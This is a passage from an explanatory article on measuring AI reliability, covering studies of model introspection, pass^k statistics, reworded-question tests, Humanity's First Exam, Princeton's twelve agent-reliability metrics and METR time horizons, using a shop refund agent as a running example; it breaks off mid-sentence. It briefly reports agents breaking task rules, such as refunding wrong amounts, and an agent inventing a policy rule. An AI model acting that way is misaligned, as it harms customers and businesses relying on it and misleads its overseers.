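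Later results are mostly negative. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting whether their own answers were right. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own past behaviour and predicted what they would do next. Their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28.

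*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped outside models predict its behaviour better than explanations written by models from other families, even stronger ones.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, identified a reason the comparison can miss self-knowledge. The three models they studied tended to get the same questions right, agreeing on about 80 percent of factual questions, so signs that a question is easy for one model also help predict whether another will get it right. To remove this overlap, the team looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, classifiers trained on a model's own activations predicted its success about 5 percent better than classifiers trained on another model's activations, but they had no advantage on maths.

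The difference makes sense if each model has memorised somewhat different facts, while a hard sum is hard for all of them. The result shows that the activations contain some private information, but a separate classifier extracted it, so the model may not use it when asked about its answer. A second model with access to the agent's record might choose which refunds to check about as well as the agent itself.

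### Injected concepts and the dispute over introspection

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested self-knowledge by changing a model's internal state and asking the model about the change. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a Claude model's activations when it was about to discuss a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words. The remaining pattern represents that word's concept. Lindsey added such patterns to the model's activations, told it that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.

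A trial counted as a success if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting concepts didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions more often, so the result wasn't just a general tendency to agree.

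Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to checking one's own work. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before the reply, Claude more often accepted the word as intentional. Injecting it after the reply had no such effect. Claude therefore seems to use its earlier internal state to judge whether it meant to write something.

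Lindsey concludes that models have some introspective awareness, but that it is highly unreliable. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) that the evidence doesn't establish even this much if introspection means monitoring one's own internal states. To count as introspection, they say, a model's report must depend on information that isn't available from the input, and it must come from a representation of the model's own state, not just from the state itself. A model also uses its internal state when it classifies a film review as positive, but this isn't usually considered introspection.

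Singh and colleagues first re-examined studies in which models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. In one, the labels described how strongly a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France, competed with the model's knowledge. Llama 3 70B predicted this strength correctly 39 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. A simple classifier given only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 51 percent. The task therefore didn't require access to the model's internal state.

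They then added a condition to Lindsey's injection test. In some trials, they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. A model that specifically detects injections should not report one in these trials. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 11 percent of trials with a real injection and in 49 percent of trials with only the misleading text. When Llama 3.1 70B could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, it didn't reliably distinguish the two. With one wording of the question, it identified real injections 40 percent of the time and answered that the prompt had been manipulated 38 percent of the time.

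Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only detect that something is unusual. This explanation is convincing for the open models they tested, but they had no access to the Claude models in Lindsey's study. The explanation also fits Lindsey's "bread" experiment less well, because the effect there depended on injecting the concept that matched the word.

Both sides accept that injections can change what a model reports, but they disagree about whether an accurate report is evidence that the model monitors its own state. Lindsey acknowledges not having shown directly that a model represents its own state, and Singh and colleagues say that passing their stricter test wouldn't prove it either. Researchers often use a random pattern of the same size as a control for an injected concept, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that patterns of equal size can disrupt a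 model's processing by different amounts.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) suggests that a model's confidence can draw on both its internal state and what it has learned about its past performance. The researchers trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering. The test topics differed from the training topics. Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, a number read from their activations had a correlation of 0.73. Part of the improvement may come from measuring confidence from activations instead of using the models' stated confidence.

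The team then compared the trained confidence with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability a model assigned to the right option. Consistency was how strongly it favoured any one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / ln(number of options)

Here H is the entropy of the option probabilities, calculated the same way as semantic entropy. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 97 percent to a wrong option and 1 percent to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

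On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about new topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Across the ten models, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy on questions similar to the training data, and more strongly with consistency on less similar ones. Qwen therefore gave high confidence to many medical questions that it got wrong every time.

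Yax and colleagues compare a model's use of consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model draws on its own state. They compare its local knowledge of accuracy to what an outside observer could learn from its record. Singh and colleagues set stricter conditions. To meet the first, researchers would have to show that a classifier that sees only the question can't predict the model's consistency as well as the model can. Even then, a number that follows consistency might not represent the model's state in the sense Singh and colleagues require. The dispute is partly about terminology, since Liu and colleagues found in their survey that researchers don't agree on how to define metacognition in language models.

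The practical limit for the shop is the same under either interpretation. Training on past refunds could teach the agent which familiar requests it tends to get wrong. On a new kind of request, its confidence would mostly reflect how settled its decision is, so it could miss an error that it makes every time.

### A betting test from the DeepMind contest

A model that predicts its errors accurately may still fail to act on the prediction. While working on the metacognition track of DeepMind's contest, zxsimon considered testing this with bets. A model that can win £1 or lose £4 should bet only if its confidence is above 80 percent. The penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues works the same way. If the model's stated confidence is 95 percent but it refuses the bet, its choice doesn't match that confidence. The method assumes that the model isn't risk-averse.

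zxsimon's account gives no results for the metacognition entry. The prize-winning benchmark, Turn Bench, which includes the farming game, tests executive functions, so its scores don't measure how often a model detects its own errors.

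## Repeating and rewording the same question

A refund agent that can't recognise its own errors is still manageable if those errors are predictable, but running a test once won't show whether they are. Evaluators therefore repeat each question many times, and reword it or change details that shouldn't affect the answer.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Pass@1 is the chance that a system succeeds at a task in one try, pass@k is the chance that it succeeds in at least one of k tries, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that it succeeds in all k. A benchmark's score on each measure is the average over its tasks.

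The second measure suits programming, where a developer can generate ten versions of a program, test them all and keep one that works. A shop can't send a customer ten refunds and keep the right one. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents, therefore introduced pass^k. If an evaluator runs a task n times and records c successes, the estimates for that task are

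pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, or 0 if b is larger than a. The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs in which every run succeeded.

Suppose the agent handles the message about the missing kettle ten times and gets it right eight times. There are 210 ways to pick four of the ten runs, and 70 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 33 percent. Only two runs failed, so every group of four contains at least one success, and pass@4 is 100 percent.

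Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power instead overestimates pass^4 on average, because a rate that is too high by chance raises the result more than a rate that is too low by the same amount lowers it. Here it gives 0.8^4, or 41 percent. The error shrinks with more runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used 20 runs for each of 507 business tasks. If a task succeeds in 16 of 20 runs, the formula gives 38 percent, while the fourth power still gives 41 percent.

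### How an average hides the pattern of failure

Evaluators can use pass^k to distinguish agents that have the same accuracy but fail in different patterns. One agent in the table has a 5 percent chance of failing on each question, and the other always fails on the same 5 percent. The last column shows how often each agent is right if the shop runs it three times and takes the majority answer.

| Pattern of failure | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Majority of three |
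|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, one time in twenty | 95% | 99.999% | 81% | 99% |
| Always on the same one question in twenty | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Running the agent three times nearly eliminates the random errors, at three times the cost, but has no effect on the fixed ones.

If a system's average accuracy is p, its pass^k, the chance that it succeeds on all k tries at a question, must lie between p^k and p. The closer pass^k is to p, the more the system's failures cluster on particular questions. In the shopping tasks that Yao and colleagues ran in 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 percent of single tries and had a pass^8 of about 25 percent. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2 percent, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and done much worse on others.

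### How many runs a reliability claim needs

Ten perfect runs are weak evidence of reliability. An agent that fails 10 percent of the time still has about a 35 percent chance of completing ten runs without a failure.

An agent with failure rate f has probability (1 − f)^n of completing n independent runs without failing. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below f, an evaluator needs enough perfect runs to bring this probability down to 5 percent. For a failure rate of 1 percent, that takes about 300 runs, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. The number of runs needed is approximately 3/f.

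| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Runs needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| Fails less than 5% of the time | 59 |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 299 |
| Fails less than 0.1% of the time | 2,995 |
| Fails less than 0.001% of the time | about 300,000 |

A single failure raises the number needed for the 1 percent claim to about 470.

The last row corresponds to 99.999 percent reliability, which engineers call five nines. A system with three nines (99.9 percent) fails 1,000 times in a million requests, and one with five nines fails 10 times. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue that near-perfect benchmark scores hide such differences. They calculate that an evaluator needs about 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million. This is far more than in the table because they want to estimate the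 rate itself, not just an upper limit on it. They look for a method that needs fewer runs, which is possible because failures tend to cluster in a small part of the range of inputs.

Clustering also makes the 300-run rule easy to misuse. Suppose a shop's agent always fails on 2 percent of the requests it receives and handles the rest correctly. If an evaluator picks 30 requests at random and runs each ten times, there is a 55 percent chance that the sample includes no problem requests. All 300 runs would then succeed, although the true failure rate is twice the 1 percent ceiling. With 300 different requests run once each, the chance of missing the problem is about 0.2 percent. A claim about requests in general therefore needs many different requests, because repeating a few only supports claims about those few.

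Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k often gives unstable and possibly misleading rankings of models when evaluators run each question only a few times.

### Why answers vary with random sampling switched off

Evaluators can switch off random sampling by setting the temperature to 0, so that the software always picks the most likely next word. The same prompt should then always get the same answer, but on a commercial service it may not.

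The usual cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model performs billions of such operations for each word. Their order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other customers' requests the server is processing at the same time.

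The differences are tiny and usually don't matter. But if "approve" and "decline" are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can determine which one the model outputs, and the rest of the reply follows from that word. Whether a customer gets a refund could then depend on how busy the server was. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of the calculations, though this usually slows the model down. A provider may also update the model without changing its name, so evaluators should record the date of each run.

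Switching off sampling can make an agent look more reliable than it is. If "approve" has a probability of 51 percent, the agent will approve the request almost every time at temperature 0, and a test that repeats the same message will show near-perfect consistency. But a slightly different message could reverse the decision, and evaluators can detect that only by changing the message.

### The Alice in Wonderland study

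Alice has three brothers and five sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is six, because Alice is his sister too. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave language models four versions of this puzzle that differed only in the numbers, none above seven. They used three sets of instructions, which told the model to think carefully, to give only the answer, or just to put the answer in a certain format. They ran each combination of model, version and instructions at least 30 times.

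Changing the numbers made a large difference. In 60 runs per version, GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, whichever instructions it received. A benchmark containing only one of these versions would have shown either near-perfect or near-zero performance on essentially the same problem.

To find the cause, the team kept the first sentence and replaced the question with an easier one, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. The models answered these consistently whatever the numbers were. They could therefore read the sentence, count Alice as a girl and add small numbers. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise that the four versions had the same structure. The puzzle's assumption that all the children have the same parents can't explain the differences, because every version makes it.

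The conventional models in the study included GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. Many models scored close to zero overall, despite scoring high on standard benchmarks that are harder. Reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did clearly better on average, but their scores still varied strongly with the numbers used in the question.

These models date from early 2025 or before, so the study doesn't show whether those of late 2026 still fail. A fair test of newer models would need a new puzzle, because they may have trained on this one. Nezhurina and colleagues found signs of such training in Claude 3.5 Sonnet by comparing its results on puzzles that were public before its release with its results on later ones. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the puzzle also raised its score from zero to a strong one.

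The question's writer should avoid any set of numbers that lets a model get the right answer by a shortcut. For instance, if Alice has three brothers and two sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has, a model that just repeats the number of brothers will correctly answer three.

Small changes also lower scores on larger benchmarks. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and Liu (2025) wrote "cousin prompts", similar requests with small differences, and tested whether 46 models handled them reliably. Performance fell by up to 61.8 percent. Some cousin prompts change what the user wants, so the test measures attention to detail as well as consistency.

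*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that six models scored an average of 7.0 points lower on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. That is similar to the drops on the reworded WinoGrande questions. The paper attributes much of the loss to memorised questions, but memorisation explains only part of the pattern, because the paper found the most contamination in science and mathematics, while scores fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each.

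### Humanity's First Exam

The leading models of late 2026 have taken Humanity's First Exam, a test combining repetition with variation that Google DeepMind released on 24 November. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four, each with an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

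Kelly and colleagues chose the seeds in four steps:

1. They collected popular posts on X and Reddit about elementary mistakes by new models, and expanded them into 500 trial prompts.
2. They used these prompts to identify 23 separate skills, such as counting objects or following a rule exactly.
3. They wrote new prompts for each skill and ran them four times on five models: the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They kept a prompt only if at least one model made at least one error.
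4. Reviewers checked that the task was simple to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a leading model's failure would seem absurd. The paper calls this last criterion "shock value".

This left 321 seeds, and the final exam has 136 families covering 20 of the skills. Only four families are about commonsense and physical reasoning, so the exam mainly tests consistency on easy tasks and is a poor measure of common sense in particular. Google DeepMind has published 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private to limit contamination.

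Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. Faisal reports that each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or code. The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. Suppose a model answers three of the prompts correctly in all six runs and the fourth in five of six. Under the estimator from τ-bench, pass^4 is 1 for each of the first three prompts and C(5, 4) / C(6, 4), or 5/15, for the fourth. The family score is the product of these four values, 33 percent, although the model made only one error in 24 answers.

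The top five models got 96 to 98 percent of answers right on single tries but averaged 85.8 percent on family pass^4, the share of families a model solved every time. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8 percent on single tries and 92.4 percent on family pass^4. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5 percent on family pass^4 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent. The weakest model scored 18.6 percent, although it solved 98.5 percent or more of the families at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between solving a family at least once and solving it every time the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

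If GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2 percent error rate were spread evenly, it would score 0.978^16, or about 70 percent, on the stricter measure, family pass^4. It actually scored 92.4 percent, much closer to the upper limit of 97.8 percent, so most of its errors must fall in a small number of families.

Prompts in the same family tend to fail together, so the exam gives less precise scores than 544 unrelated questions would. Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Kelly and colleagues calculated the uncertainty by drawing whole families at random 10,000 times and recomputing the scores. For a score of 92.4 percent on 136 families, the margin of error is up to about 4.5 points, so a lead of a point or two on the leaderboard means little.

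### Errors of perception and the limits of longer reasoning

Errors in visual perception account for 73 percent of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Rojas attributes 31 percent of all wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, and 23 percent to miscounting objects. The high share is partly because 58 percent of the prompts include pictures, but models also made errors at least about twice as often on those prompts as on prompts with text alone.

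More reasoning before the answer helped far less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols. This makes sense if the mistake occurs when the model processes the picture. If the model registers five mugs instead of six, it can still reach the wrong total however long it reasons. With a text problem, the model still has the exact wording and can go back to check each step.

Tests of harder visual tasks gave similar results. Scale Labs and Elorian found that longer reasoning didn't improve scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense and sometimes lowered them. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, a set of 388 tasks such as following a line through a maze. Adults scored 94.1 percent, while the best model in January 2026, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 percent. Most of the leading models did worse than the average three-year-old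 on a smaller version of the test. In one error, the model described a shape at length but missed its exact outline, so it picked the wrong piece to fill a gap.

Current models have probably improved on those January scores. Google reports significant progress on Humanity's First Exam in the six months before its release. But developers can't fix most of the remaining errors just by letting a model think for longer.

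### Choosing prompts because models fail them

Humanity's First Exam uses questions that models had already failed, so, like BrainBench, it doesn't measure how often a model fails on everyday questions in general. The leading models would presumably score higher on an ordinary mix of everyday requests, and the gap between one try and many would be smaller.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert questions, excluded any question that the leading models of the time could answer correctly. Humanity's First Exam was less strict and required only one error in 20 runs, which can easily happen by chance. If each of the five models had a 2 percent chance of a random error on each run, a question would still have a 33 percent chance of qualifying. Humanity's First Exam may therefore mix real blind spots with questions that a model got wrong by chance.

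The choice of models for this filter could also affect the ranking. Two of the five came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and OpenAI models have the two highest scores on single tries. If newer models share weaknesses with their predecessors, the seeds probably reflect Google's and Anthropic's weaknesses more than OpenAI's. Evaluators could test for this by rescoring the models on only the seeds that GPT-5.5 got wrong.

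"Shock value" adds a different bias by favouring failures that make a good story over those that cost users money. If a refund agent misread an order date, the error would attract no attention on social media, but it could matter far more to the shop than a miscounted mug.

The human baseline covers only single attempts. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every seed in the final exam correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8 percent. If that average covers the final seeds, about 37 percent of them received one wrong answer from the four raters. The questions are easy, but not so easy that nearly every adult gets them right. The leading models score 96 to 98 percent on single attempts, above the raters' average, even though the raters' answers helped decide which seeds to keep.

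Nobody has shown that people would do better than the models on family pass^4. A person who made random slips at the raters' rate would get all 16 answers in a family right only about 21 percent of the time. People would probably do better, since someone who has understood a question can usually answer it again. Evaluators could test this by giving the same people all four versions of each question on several days, far enough apart for them to forget their earlier answers.

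## Measuring the reliability of agents

Each prompt in Humanity's First Exam needs only one short answer, whereas an agent processing a refund must take several steps. It can reach the right result by a different route each time, at ten times the usual cost, or without checking the customer's identity. A success rate doesn't capture these differences. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have developed the most thorough procedure so far for measuring reliability. They took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, turned them into twelve metrics and tested 15 models.

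### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
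| Consistency | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | How much accuracy survives when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much accuracy survives when the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely confidence matches the success rate |
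| Predictability | Discrimination | How well confidence separates successes from failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Both of these together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the consequences are when it does break one |

To measure outcome consistency, evaluators run each task several times and calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. They then average the results over all tasks. An agent that solves a task in four of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. An agent that solves it in one of five also scores 0.36, because it is just as predictable. An agent scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.04 if three succeed.

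Two refund agents can both be right 80 percent of the time but score differently. An agent that always fails on the same kinds of request and always succeeds on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds four times in five on every kind scores 0.36. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so evaluators should read the metric alongside accuracy or pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all of k tries.

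With only five runs, luck inflates the score. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success on every task should score 0, but it will average 0.2, because on some tasks four or all five runs will have the same result by chance. Accuracy also affects the score, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent with 90 percent accuracy can't score below 0.64, while one with 50 percent accuracy can score 0. An early preprint of the paper stated the calculation wrongly, so anyone quoting these scores should check which version they come from.

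Two further metrics compare the mix and sequence of the agent's actions across runs. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy, pays and sends an email, but on the next run it checks the policy before looking up the order. The mix of actions is the same, so the first metric is 1. For the second, evaluators count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, divide by the length of the longer sequence and subtract the result from 1. Here the sequences have four actions and differ by two edits, so the score is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. The resource metric falls as costs vary more. If successful runs cost 10p on average with a standard deviation of 5p, the score for cost is e^(−5/10), or about 0.61.

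It's debatable whether a shop should care about the order. Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that more consistency isn't always better, since a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time and an agent with several routes to a solution may cope better with obstacles. They reply that users can leave out or reweight any metric that doesn't suit their purpose. That is sensible for a single buyer, but a published overall score depends on weights that many readers wouldn't choose.

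Each robustness metric divides accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy, capped at 1. If the refund agent gets 80 percent of messages right normally and 72 percent when its tools fail, it scores 0.9. The ratio shows only the net change in accuracy. If rewording the requests makes the agent fail on ten messages it used to get right and succeed on ten it used to get wrong, its accuracy stays the same and it scores 1.

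To measure safety, a language model reads the record of each task and looks for broken rules. It rates the worst violation in each task as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 10 of 100 tasks, eight times with low severity and twice with high. Compliance is 0.9, the average severity of the violations is 0.4, and the combined safety score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.96. An agent that breaks a rule in only four tasks, all with high severity, gets the same score, so a buyer needs to see both compliance and average severity.

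The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier-based measure of predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does great damage in the remaining 1 percent could still have a high average.

### GAIA, τ-bench and the test conditions

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). The team tested them on two benchmarks. One of them, GAIA, has 165 questions in the set the team used. Answering them takes several steps of web browsing, reading files or running code, and people typically get more than 90 percent right.

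τ-bench, by Yao and colleagues, is much closer to the refund agent's job. A language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, with a history, a personality and something it wants, such as an earlier flight. The agent talks to this customer, looks things up in a database and changes bookings or pays refunds under a written policy. It passes only if the database ends up exactly as it should. This makes grading strict and automatic, but it can't show whether the agent skipped an identity check along the way, which is why Rabanser and colleagues also assessed the full record. They used only the airline tasks.

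The tests varied the conditions as follows:

- **Repetition.** Each model ran every task five times.
- **Wording.** GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One GAIA example ends in "latest census pls".
- **Faults.** The test software made tool calls fail with a probability of 20 percent. Three-quarters of the faults were timeouts, server errors or refusals because of too many requests.
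- **Formats.** Database fields got new names, "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", and replies came inside an extra layer of structure.
- **Confidence.** After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

The test was probably easier than it sounds. In the paper's pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of success, so only 10.5 percent of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) remain after the retries. If the software worked this way, the agent saw an error on about 2 percent of its calls, not 20. In the accompanying text, the agent does the retrying, which would be a harder test.

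The agent rated its confidence at the end of the same conversation in which it did the work. That would be the easiest way for a shop to get the ratings, but Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own code less accurately in the conversation where they wrote it than in a new one. Asking for the ratings in a new conversation might therefore improve the predictability scores without any change in the models.

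### Grading errors in τ-bench

Twenty-four of the 50 original airline tasks were faulty. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions in these tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues based their main results on the other 26. They also compared those results with scores on all 50.

Accuracy was clearly higher without the faulty tasks. Predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, with the largest gain in calibration, while consistency and robustness showed no reliable change. Suppose, for example, that an agent solves all 50 tasks on every run and is 90 percent confident each time, but a faulty answer key marks 24 of them wrong. Its measured accuracy is 52 percent, so it looks overconfident by 38 points. On the 26 sound tasks, its accuracy is 100 percent and it is underconfident by 10 points. Its outcome consistency is 1 in both cases, because the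 key marks the same tasks wrong on every run.

Repeating a test won't reveal a faulty answer key, and a high consistency score is no reason to trust the key. Removing the faulty tasks also makes the accuracy estimate less precise. With 26 tasks left, an agent that always solves 70 percent of them and never solves the rest has a margin of error of about 18 points on its accuracy. Running each task five times does not reduce that margin.

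### What changed over 24 months

Overall reliability rose only a little over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, even among the latest models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that steady behaviour is easier with τ-bench's fixed set of tools than on the open web.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, and agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. They chose similar kinds of action each time, but the order varied much more, and on GAIA the amount of computing they used for the same task varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper's explanation is that larger models may know more ways to tackle a task and therefore vary more. But a weak model that fails the hard tasks every time also scores well on outcome consistency.

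Some of the newer models' inconsistency may come from random sampling. The team switched sampling off where it could, by setting the temperature to 0, but reasoning models don't offer that option and ran on their providers' default settings. Five of the six models that the paper classes as reasoning models date from 2025 or 2026. Most of the older models ran without sampling, so their scores may overstate how consistent they are in everyday use, where developers often leave it on.

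Agents coped with tool faults and changed formats almost perfectly on τ-bench and well on GAIA. Reworded requests caused more problems. Most of the leading models handled them on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few sensible actions to choose from, while on the open web the same misreading can start a different search, and every later step builds on it. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that rewording does more harm than technical failure, but this is less surprising if the agents met an error on only one call in fifty.

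Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only consistently underconfident model. On τ-bench, every agent was still severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had made even modest progress.

Discrimination didn't improve on GAIA, and some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. It generally improved on τ-bench, but from almost nothing. If agents had skipped the τ-bench tasks they were least confident about, most would have been no more accurate on the rest than if they had skipped tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 would have been more accurate, and only slightly. On GAIA, most models would have been at least somewhat more accurate. These results matter more to a shop than the calibration result, because the shop needs good discrimination to choose which refunds a clerk should check.

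Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most violations were classed as low or medium severity, partly because of how they were scored. GPT-4o rated each violation from 0 to 10, and its instructions described 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposed personal data as an example. But when the ratings were converted to weights, those above 5.5 and up to 8 counted as medium.

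The results come from two benchmarks, with one set of tools and instructions for each. Rabanser and colleagues warn that the same models could behave quite differently in another setup, such as a commercial coding agent. None of the 15 models is among the leading models of late 2026.

### Recovery, reasoning and exposure

A shop that sends £400 by mistake will want to know how soon anyone will notice and whether it can get the money back. None of the twelve metrics measures either. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a review from September 2026, therefore adds two dimensions for agents that act on the world or keep a memory. The first is recoverability, which evaluators can measure by the average times to detect and repair a failure and by how often the system can undo an action. An agent that holds each payment for an hour may make as many errors as one that pays at once, but it loses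 less money.

The second is governability, which is whether people can audit and restrict the agent over time. For example, the shop should be able to find out which policy document led to a decision. It should also be able to delete a customer's data from the agent's memory and prove that it has done so.

The review also proposes to score the reasoning behind an action. If the refund agent invents a rule that happens to lead to the right payment, τ-bench passes it, but the review counts this as a failure. The review counts stopping to ask a person as a success when the agent lacks the information to go on. Scoring reasoning is hard because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. The review therefore recommends checking each step against earlier premises or the output of a tool, rather than treating a fluent explanation as proof.

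Its most useful proposal may be to divide the number of failures by exposure, the amount of use in which they could have occurred. Between December 2017 and November 2019, for example, Waymo reported 224 occasions in California on which a self-driving car left autonomous mode, and Zoox reported 58. But Waymo had driven so much further that its rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox. For agents, exposure would be measured in hours of work or number of tool calls instead of miles.

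Even when a rate accounts for exposure, a decline may not mean the system is improving. Waymo's rate fell by about 2 percent a month, but its monthly counts varied so much that the decline could have been chance. If a shop sees two wrong refunds in June and one in July, that drop could also be chance.

Adding a second agent to check the first makes reliability harder to calculate. If each agent misses 5 percent of errors independently, both will miss 0.25 percent. But agents built on the same model tend to fail together, and if they miss exactly the same errors, the pair still misses 5 percent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* therefore advises against multiplying failure rates unless there is evidence that the failures are independent.

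According to the review, most studies of agents use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers made up. These studies can show how an agent fails, but not how often it would fail in real use. The same limitation applies to the Princeton results, which are based on simulated airline customers and a fault rate that the researchers chose.

### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success

The Princeton metrics describe how an agent behaves on a given set of tasks. METR, a research nonprofit, instead starts with a required success rate and works out how long a task can be before the agent falls below it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) calls this length the time horizon. Length is the time a human expert needs for the task, which an agent usually finishes several times faster.

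METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Pay skilled professionals to do each task, and take the geometric mean of the times in which they succeed. For some tasks, METR has to estimate the time instead.
2. Run the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
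4. Read off the length at which the curve passes through 50 percent, or 80 percent.

The curve has the form

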